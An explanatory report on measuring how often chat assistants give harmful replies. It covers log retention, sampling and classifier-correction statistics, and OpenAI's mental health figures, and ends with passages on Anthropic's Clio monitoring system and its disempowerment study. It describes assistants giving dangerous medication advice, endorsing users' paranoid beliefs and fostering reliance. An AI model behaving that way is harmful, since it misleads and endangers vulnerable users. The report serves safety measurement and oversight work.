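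The parties then fought over a separate sample of 20 million de-identified chats, which OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the news organizations wanted the sample partly to measure how often ChatGPT produced false outputs and attributed them to the Times. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand it over, and on December 2 she refused to reconsider. Stein affirmed her rulings on January 5, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, but Wang rejected the offer.

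For estimating a rate, the full sample of 20 million chats is much more useful than the results of a search. A search finds only the occurrences that match its terms, and conversations chosen that way give no denominator. The full sample provides one, and a behavior that occurs once in a million chats should appear in it about 20 times. But the sample includes only chats that users kept, so it can't be used to correct for the ones they deleted.

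Wang found that de-identification and a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and for what purpose, addressed the privacy concerns. Many users would probably disagree. After OpenAI confirmed that it was keeping deleted chats, one user's incredulous post drew more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

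### Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will set a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

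Six months of logs would easily cover the invented incident, but a general chat assistant is not automatically high-risk, so the requirement may not apply. Article 12 also does not expressly require logs to include full prompts and replies. A log of times, versions and error events might satisfy it without containing enough information to count cases of bad advice.

### Bounding the traffic that nobody logged

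Suppose that customers with zero retention ran a further 6 million conversations on the invented faulty update. The developer knows this number from its usage statistics. It can't measure their rate of bad advice, but it can put limits on it:

unlogged occurrences = unlogged conversations × logged rate × *k*

Here *k* is the ratio of the unlogged rate to the logged rate. With a logged rate of 0.125% and *k* between 0 and 3, these customers add between 0 and 22,500 occurrences, bringing the total to between 32,500 and 55,000. If the developer assumed equal rates, it would report 40,000, which looks more precise but is supported only by that assumption.

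The lower limit makes sense if most of these customers run coding tools that never discuss medicine. The upper limit is harder to defend because a single customer could exceed it. Suppose, as before, that 260,000 of the 26 million logged conversations concerned prescription medicines, and that all 32,500 occurrences were among them. The rate in that group would be 12.5%, a hundred times the average. At that rate, one pharmacy helpline with 200,000 conversations would produce 25,000 occurrences, more than the upper limit for all 6 million. Healthcare companies are among the customers most likely to want zero retention, so the developer should list its unlogged customers by industry and set a separate *k* for each group before it publishes a range.

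### Narrowing the range without keeping everything

Longer retention would make all of this easier, but it has drawbacks. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that attackers can steal stored text and courts can demand it. The article adds that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the 30-day rule, and that the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its verified tests on the model because that would expose its private questions. A hospital or law firm may also have no right to let an outside company store its clients' secrets. Most conversations will never be part of an incident, so keeping their text for years exposes people to risk for no benefit. There are three narrower options.

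The developer can ask customers to search their own logs. Both companies' new monitoring systems give customers a larger role. Anthropic's sends flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. In the invented example, if customers with 4 million of the 6 million conversations searched them and found 4,000 occurrences, the other 2 million would add 0 to 7,500, and the range for the whole group would shrink to 4,000 to 11,500. All customers would need to use the same criteria and report how many conversations they searched. Customers who fear being sued may search less carefully or not reply.

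A developer can also store classifier scores and discard the text. Anthropic already keeps scores for up to seven years when its systems flag a chat. Scores reveal far less than a transcript, but they help only if someone wrote the right criteria before the incident. A classifier built to catch cyberattacks produces no score for "told a patient to stop a blood thinner", and without the text nobody can add one later or check the old scores for mistakes.

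The third option, short-lived encrypted samples, seems best for counting. For some API customers, OpenAI already reserves the right to keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. A random 1% of the 6 million conversations in the invented example would be 60,000. If a perfectly accurate classifier found 75 occurrences among them, the estimate would be 7,500, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5,900 to 9,400, instead of a range from 0 to 22,500. The sample would have to be random, because flagged content alone would again bias the estimate toward what the classifiers already looked for. The sample would also expire like any other log, and the developer still could not warn people whose conversations were in the other 99%.

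## Estimating a rate with samples and classifiers

Once the surviving conversations are safe from deletion, an investigator can estimate how many of them contain the harmful behavior. The simplest method is to draw conversations at random from the exposure window and have people read them against the written criteria. The estimate is the share they mark as occurrences multiplied by the number of exposed conversations. This method needs no classifier, but people must read many conversations when the behavior is rare.

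### Random samples

In the invented medication incident, 0.125% of the 26 million exposed conversations contain the bad advice. Reviewers who read 5,000 random conversations should expect about 6 occurrences. If they find exactly 6, they would estimate 31,200 occurrences in total, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11,000 to 68,000.

For a chosen margin of error, the number of conversations to read is:

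conversations ≈ 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *r*²)

Here *p* is the prevalence, *r* is the margin as a fraction of *p*, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. In the invented incident this gives:

| Margin of error | Occurrences reviewers need to find | Conversations they need to read |
|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 12,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 77,000 |
| ±10% | 384 | 307,000 |

The middle column is nearly the same for any rare behavior, because precision depends on how many occurrences the sample contains. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing the 77,000 conversations in the second row would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

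These figures apply only if reviewers draw each conversation independently. If they pick 1,000 users and read five conversations from each, they learn less, because someone who got the bad advice once is more likely to have got it again. With a correlation of 0.3 between conversations from the same user, the 5,000 conversations give about as precise an estimate as 2,300 independent ones, since 5,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 2,300.

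If *n* random conversations contain no occurrences, the 95% upper limit on the prevalence is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result known as the rule of three. This limit is the prevalence *p* at which the chance of finding no occurrences, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is 5%. In the invented incident, a team that reads 1,000 conversations has a 29% chance of finding no bad advice. It could then claim only that the prevalence is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 78,000 occurrences.

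The limit is higher if one sighting isn't enough to establish a behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT replies for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This put their detection threshold at about 0.003%, nearly seven times the limit given by the rule of three.

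### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier can read all 26 million conversations, but it makes mistakes. The share it flags, *q*, is made up of true occurrences that it catches and harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. With *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

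*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose the classifier in the invented incident flags 0.40% of conversations, or 104,000, and has 80% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity. The corrected rate is 0.001 ÷ 0.797, or about 0.125%, which gives about 32,600 occurrences, less than a third of the number flagged.

The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. The same calculation gives 16,300 occurrences at 99.65% and 48,900 at 99.75%. At 99.55% the result is negative, because the expected number of false alarms exceeds the number of flags the classifier raised.

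To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 46,000 harmless conversations. A random sample large enough to contain that many would also contain about 57 occurrences, and counting those would give a margin of ±26%, about half the margin of the corrected rate. The investigator would therefore do better to ignore the classifier. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists had a similar warning in 2003, when an analysis showed that the corrected estimate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

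The formula works much better for common behaviors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the raw share is too high when the true rate is low, and too low when the true rate is high. The crossover is at (1 − *Sp*) ÷ (2 − *Se* − *Sp*), which in the invented incident is about 1.5%. They also give a variance for the corrected rate that includes the error in measuring the classifier:

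variance = [*q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *m*₀ + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The classifier processes *n* conversations, and people label *m*₀ harmless ones and *m*₁ true occurrences to measure its accuracy. When *p* is tiny, the factor *p*² makes the sensitivity term nearly zero. In the invented incident, measuring sensitivity on 100 labeled occurrences would leave a margin of only about 3,200 occurrences, while measuring the false positive rate on 46,000 labeled harmless conversations leaves a margin of 16,300. The best split of a labeling budget would be about 110 harmless conversations for every true occurrence.

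Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten labels of each type, to find the right split. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be fine for a benchmark score, but it's far too wide for a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 800.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the method to peer review, a setting that suits it. The study used GPT-5.4 to label pairs drawn from different reviews of the same scientific paper as similar or not. On 164 pairs that people had labeled, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The study computed a confidence interval from 10,000 simulations, each of which redrew the sensitivity and specificity and resampled whole papers, because pairs from the same paper resemble one another. An incident investigator could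 do the same with users in place of papers, but would need far more labels. The study's specificity estimate is based on 3 mistakes in 94 dissimilar pairs, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. Even 0.7% is more than the 0.40% that the invented classifier flags in total.

### Labeling the flagged and unflagged groups separately

Nearly all of the 46,000 labels only confirm that the classifier was right not to flag a conversation. Measuring false alarms among the flagged conversations, where they occur, takes far fewer labels. In stratified sampling, the investigator draws one random sample from the flagged group and another from the unflagged group, estimates each separately, and adds the results.

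In the invented incident, reviewers label 1,000 of the 104,000 flagged conversations and find that 25% are true occurrences. That gives 26,000 occurrences, with an interval from 23,200 to 28,800. They then label 5,000 of the 25.9 million unflagged conversations and find one occurrence, which scales up to about 5,200 that the classifier missed, with an interval from 130 to 28,900.

The total is 31,200, and combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly 25,000 to 55,000. The lower end is already well established after only 6,000 labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about what the classifier missed, so further labeling should go to the unflagged group. Labeling that group is dull, but without it the 26,000 would be only a minimum.

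The investigator can also divide the conversations by topic. If all the bad advice is among the 260,000 conversations about prescription medicines, reading 5,000 of those would turn up about 625 occurrences and give a margin of only 7%. But the topic filter may miss conversations that contain slang, misspelled brand names or a photo of a pill bottle. If reviewers also read 5,000 conversations outside the group and find nothing, by the rule of three there could still be up to 15,400 occurrences there. An investigator might reasonably argue that advice to stop a medicine is very unlikely in a conversation about tax returns, but this assumes that the filter sorts conversations correctly, so the estimate should come with evidence that someone tested it.

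### Sampling by classifier score

Many classifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no. Reviewers can then read mostly high-scoring conversations, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection and the investigator corrects for the unequal chances. A conversation with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 conversations, and one with a 1 in 5,000 chance counts as 5,000.

Social media companies developed this kind of measurement to estimate how much rule-breaking content their users see. They usually define prevalence as the share of views that went to such content, because one post may get a million views and another none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. A post's chance of being sampled depends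 on its views and its risk score, and a language model labels the sampled posts. With the same labeling budget, using the score raised the share of violating posts in the sample 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy.

The scores affect only which items are sampled, so a poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In the Pinterest team's simulations, a severe loss of accuracy in the scores widened the confidence interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the scores is a worse mistake. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but sampling in proportion to its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did. Low-scoring violations are then sampled so rarely that each one gets a very large weight in the estimate.

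When violations are rare, Dobi and colleagues worry more about false alarms than misses, because false alarms can easily double the count, while misses lower it only by the share missed. They therefore write their prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. They normally report the uncorrected rate, but as a rule of thumb they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the invented incident, the false-alarm rate is three quarters of the measured prevalence.

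### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach uses human labels from a plain random sample and adjusts them with the classifier's results on everything else. A refined version of this approach, PPI++, calculates:

prevalence = share of true occurrences in the labeled sample + λ × (flagged share of all conversations − flagged share of the labeled sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the classifier tracks the human labels. In the invented incident, the best value is about 0.25. Suppose reviewers label 5,000 random conversations and find 6 occurrences (0.12%), while the classifier flags 25 of the same conversations (0.50%). The classifier flags only 0.40% of all conversations, so the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged conversations than the full set. The adjusted estimate is 0.12% − 0.25 × 0.10%, or 0.095%, which lowers the estimated number of occurrences from 31,200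 to 24,700.

Fiedler reports that PPI++ is more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the classifier is weak. But a random sample still contains few occurrences, so PPI++ helps only modestly. For a margin of ±20% in the invented incident, it would reduce the number of labels required from 77,000 to about 61,000. Concentrating the labels on suspicious conversations reduces that number far more.

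The methods also rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labeled sample comes from different traffic than the conversations under study. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula from these two rates. Measuring the classifier once and reusing the results for every new model version therefore works only if both rates stay the same across versions.

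Fiedler tested what happens when a grader's error rates differ between models. He had two graders mark answers from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. He summarized each grader's accuracy as *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than guessing. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Because the formula divides by *J*, a small error in a weak grader's measured accuracy causes a large error in the estimated rate. In one comparison, using the same grader error rates for both models reversed their ranking with high confidence.

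A classifier's error rates are likely to change in an incident like this one, because the update changed how the assistant writes. A classifier that had 99.7% specificity on the previous version's cautious replies may raise more false alarms on a version that discusses medicines more freely, and a drop of 0.05 percentage points would shift the estimate by about 16,000. Its sensitivity may also vary between languages. The investigator should therefore label a fresh sample from the faulty version, even if the developer measured the classifier carefully before the incident.

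### When the reviewers disagree

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that reviewers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. But the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed only 71–77% of the time, and some of that agreement was luck. By chance alone, two clinicians would agree on 50% of replies if each marked half of them as undesirable, and on 68% if each marked 20%.

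Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% observed agreement, kappa is 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. The same percentage can therefore mean moderate agreement beyond chance or very little, depending on how often the clinicians objected to a reply.

Disagreement between reviewers distorts the estimate most among unflagged conversations. In the invented incident, each occurrence found in the sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations represents 5,200 occurrences, so a reviewer who misreads one conversation can add 5,200 to the count. At least two more people should read every apparent occurrence in that group. They should also recheck some of the conversations in which the first reviewer found no occurrence, because otherwise the corrections can only lower the count.

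Pinterest checks its labeling model against the majority vote of three people. If each person independently mislabeled 5% of cases, the majority would be wrong in only about 0.7%. Real mistakes are less independent, because a reply that confuses one person tends to confuse the others.

For borderline cases, publishing how the reviewers split is more informative than reporting only the majority verdict. Suppose that three reviewers read each of the 1,000 flagged conversations in the invented incident. All three see an occurrence in 180, at least two do in 250, and at least one does in 340. The estimated number of occurrences in the flagged group is then 18,700, 26,000 or 35,400, depending on the rule. Sampling error is about 2,800 either way, so the choice of rule matters considerably more than the sample size.

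### Definitions that drift

Reviewers' standards for what counts as an occurrence shift as they read. "Stop taking your statins" clearly counts, but "Many people feel better without statins, but ask your doctor" is harder to judge, and a reviewer who first let it pass may count it after reading forty similar replies. Reviewers usually address this by developing the criteria on a pilot sample, freezing them, and then drawing a new sample for the estimate. If the criteria have to change later, reviewers should relabel the old sample under the new criteria, so that readers can see how much of any change in the rate comes from the new wording.

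A classifier's decisions may also drift because a provider updates the language model behind it or an engineer improves its prompt. Pinterest records which versions of the policy, prompt and model produced each day's estimate, keeps the model version constant where it can, and periodically relabels old samples. When the measured prevalence jumps, the team relabels the same posts before accepting the change as real. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, inconsistent decisions and shifts in topic cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does.

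The measured size of an improvement can depend on the test, even when the results are published on the same day. On October 27, 2025, OpenAI reported that compliance on a test set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide had risen from 77% for the earlier GPT-5 version to 91% for the new one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that day, splits the subject into two tests. Scores rose from 87% to 93% on expressions of intent, and from 81% to 89% on requests for instructions. The improvement was 14 percentage points on the first test set, but 6 and 8 points on the two tests in the addendum.

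### Graders that share the faulty model's blind spots

Developers often use their own models as classifiers. For example, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies from other models in the GPT-5 series. However, a grader may have learned the same errors as the model it grades. In the invented incident, if both models had learned the false claim that blood thinners are usually unnecessary, the grader would rate the bad advice as reasonable and miss the most persuasive cases.

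Fiedler's results show how hard it is to prove that a grader is less accurate on answers from its own model family. On biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 had a *J* of only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3, an older model in the same family, and 0.53 for answers from Qwen. But Mistral Large, a grader from another developer, had nearly the same gap, and on math questions Gemma 4 was about equally accurate for both models. Gemma 3's biology answers were probably hard for any grader to judge.

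A second grader from another developer can catch some of the cases the first one misses, but two models trained on much of the same internet text may both miss others. Planting known bad replies among the conversations is a quick way to measure sensitivity, although invented examples tend to be more blatant than real ones. The best check is to have pharmacists read a random sample of unflagged conversations without seeing the grader's labels. The investigator needs that sample for the stratified estimate anyway.

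### OpenAI's mental health estimates

The best-known published prevalence estimates for a chat assistant are the ones OpenAI released in October 2025. Anthropic has also used classifiers to estimate how often conversations with Claude risk disempowering users. OpenAI's figures cover three areas:

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Claimed fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
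| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Indicators of suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

The first two columns of percentages describe users, and the last describes ChatGPT's replies. Based on the user percentages and about 800 million weekly users, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that about 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million are in each of the other two groups. These numbers can't be added together, because some users show more than one kind of sign.

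OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the true cases. It did not publish its classifiers' error rates or confidence intervals, or say whether it had corrected for false positives. Even a low false-positive rate could greatly inflate figures this small. Suppose one flagged message were enough to count a user, and the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 100,000. Someone who sent 50 messages in a week would have a 0.05% chance of being wrongly counted, which is most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania. A classifier that misses subtle signs would instead make the figures too low, and nothing OpenAI published shows which error is larger.

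The claimed reductions compare replies in real traffic with those of the GPT-5 version released on August 15, 2025. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of sensitive conversations to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI attributes the self-harm reduction to additional safeguards as well as the new model. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39% fewer undesired replies for mental health, 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance.

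OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be directly comparable. Platformer hoped the company would publish updated figures within six months to a year to show whether the changes had reduced the harms.

The updates since then have mostly measured something other than prevalence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes A/B tests in live traffic, but the error bars were wide because bad replies were rare and the tests were small. The results suggested, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant was somewhat worse on emotional reliance than the October version. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and announced new tests with simulated conversations, but gave no new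 prevalence figures. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that in tests using long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of replies, up from 86% for an earlier model.

Williams and colleagues do give rates from real traffic, and theirs count undesired replies. These are the rates per 100,000 replies for two versions of ChatGPT's reasoning model:

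| Area | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 |

Dividing these rates by the October figures does not give the share of sensitive messages that received a bad reply, because the two measurements use different definitions and different traffic. For emotional reliance, the October estimate was 30 messages per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's rate is 32 bad replies per 100,000, which would imply more bad replies than sensitive messages. The later measurement covers only reasoning models and excludes temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who opted out of letting OpenAI use their data for model improvement.

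The rise in emotional reliance is too large to be sampling error if the GPT-5.4 figures come from about 700,000 replies, the size of the study's main sample. But the change of model may not explain all of the rise, because Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. The fall in self-harm replies could be sampling error. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would be about 26 replies in that sample, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000, which includes GPT-5.2's rate.

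None of these rates is corrected for the grader's mistakes. The grader flagged 26 replies for self-harm. Even if all 26 flags were false, it would have wrongly flagged only about 3.7 in every 100,000 harmless replies, so excellent specificity doesn't show that any of the flags were correct. Reading the 26 replies would take an afternoon and would show how many were harmful, but not how many harmful replies the grader missed.

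## Analyzing private conversations in aggregate

All the sampling methods above require people to read private chats. Few users who ask an assistant about their antidepressants expect a reviewer to see the question, and in 2025 Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining replies they needed to see. A company can instead have a language model read the conversations and show staff only totals and descriptions of large groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic runs on conversations with Claude.

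### How Clio works

Clio starts from a random sample. Analysts can draw whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of selection, or draw individual replies and keep the latest one from each conversation, which favors long conversations. The choice affects estimates of prevalence. If conversations with the bad advice in the invented medication incident contain 20 replies on average and the others 5, sampling by reply would put the rate at about 0.5% of conversations, when the true figure is 0.125%.

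Next, Clio extracts attributes, called facets, from each conversation. Ordinary software computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, produces the others, such as a short answer to "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" or a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is. The model is instructed to leave names and other identifying details out of its written answers.

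Clio then turns each written answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the conversations into a chosen number of clusters. For each cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description. The model also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, since there may be thousands.

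Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. The account minimum matters because one person can have hundreds of similar chats. Finally, an auditing model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, analyzing all 26 million exposed conversations in the invented incident would cost about $12,700.

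The clusters depend heavily on which question the model answers about each conversation. In the invented incident, a sample of 100,000 exposed conversations would include about 1,000 on prescription medicines, 125 of them containing the bad advice. If Clio grouped these 1,000 by the user's request, with about 100 conversations in each cluster, the bad replies would be scattered across about ten clusters with names like "Explain side effects of statins", and an analyst would see nothing wrong. If the model were instead asked what the assistant advised about the user's medicines, the 125 would be much more likely to be grouped together.

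### Testing the pipeline

To test Clio from start to finish, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio clustered the chats and assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a second set of chats about subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which may also have made the artificial chats worse.

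Despite the 94% accuracy, Clio's count of a rare behavior can be off by much more than 6%. If 6% of all conversations are put under the wrong topic and spread evenly over the other 19, each topic receives misplaced conversations equal to about 0.3% of the total. That hardly matters for a topic that makes up 5% of the sample, but it is more than twice the 0.125% of conversations that contain the bad advice in the invented incident.

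People also checked the individual stages, which meant reading some real chats. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually omitted some requests from a long conversation on several topics, and the summaries tended to keep the most harmful one. In the medication incident, a summary could therefore leave out a question about blood thinners, because the request is harmless even when the answer is dangerous.

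To check privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had the automated auditor rate how identifiable the text was at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, about 1.5% of summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was 98% accurate on a test set of 1,237 examples. It counted text as private if it could identify an individual or a small organization, but not if it only narrowed someone down to a few thousand people.

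The audit found no private information in the cluster descriptions, but it seems to have checked fewer descriptions than its size suggests. The main text gives that size as 5,000 conversations, although an appendix lists 25,000. At about 100 conversations per cluster, the figure assumed in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would yield only about 50 descriptions. By the rule of three, finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%.

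### Finding unexpected patterns and checking classifiers

Unlike a classifier, Clio can reveal patterns without criteria written in advance. In one case it grouped many conversations in which users of different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were being used together to produce spam, and banned them. In October 2024, Anthropic launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It also ran Clio after that launch, because staff could not anticipate every way the feature might go wrong.

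The same approach could detect a faulty update early. In the invented incident, analysts could compare the clusters from the week before the update with those from day 2 and look for new or larger ones. A new cluster of conversations in which the assistant advised people to stop taking their medicines would stand out, if the analysts had asked about the assistant's replies.

Clio can also show where a classifier makes mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average concern score with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where the measures disagreed, the classifiers had often wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of a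 cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

An investigator can use this comparison to choose which unflagged conversations people should label first. It can't replace human labels, because the concern scores also come from a model, which may miss the same things the classifier misses.

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio under looser privacy rules than its researchers do. Their runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, authorized staff can link the results to accounts, and a small team may read conversations the company's systems have flagged. An incident investigator would probably need this version, since the company can't warn users without knowing which accounts received harmful advice.

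### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio's methods to measure a harm they call disempowerment, in which people are left with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mainly rated each conversation's potential to cause this harm.

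The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each type of distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret.

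| Type of distortion | What could happen | Severe potential | Detected actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In some of the detected cases of actual distortion, people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, making comments such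 as "it wasn't me".

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness and 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The potential also rose with signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

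"Potential" is close to what an incident investigator would call an occurrence, but it depends partly on the user's behavior, so the rate is not a count of bad replies. For example, a conversation is rated severe for action distortion if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Users seemed to like many of these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations with user ratings, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The share was also above the baseline when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but below it when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on artificial prompts. Picking the replies it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

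In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to those models, because it took place over several months and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. They would have preferred to use ordinary conversations for this comparison, but Anthropic keeps those only for a limited time.

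### Why the confidence intervals are too narrow

About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues used the Wilson method, a standard formula for the confidence interval of a percentage, which gives roughly 0.072% to 0.081% for this count. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the ratings.

The true rate could be outside that interval because of screening errors alone. In a test on 5,000 conversations with user feedback, Haiku 4.5 screened out about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one measure. If it missed severe reality distortion at the same rate in the main sample, the rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. The miss rate in the main sample could be quite different, though, because Haiku 4.5 kept only 7% of those conversations, compared with 22% in the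 test.

False alarms could cause a larger error in the other direction. Opus 4.5 rated about 1% of conversations as severe reality distortion. If it gave that rating wrongly to 0.5% of all the conversations it rated, about half of the reported cases would be false.

The validation was too small to rule this out. One person rated 50 English conversations on seven measures. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Mistaking moderate for severe also counts as within one level, even though it changes the number of severe cases.

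Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. The figures are good enough to show that severe cases are rare overall and that rates are much higher for personal topics than for technical ones. Without many more human labels, a small difference from one month to the next would be weak evidence of a real change.

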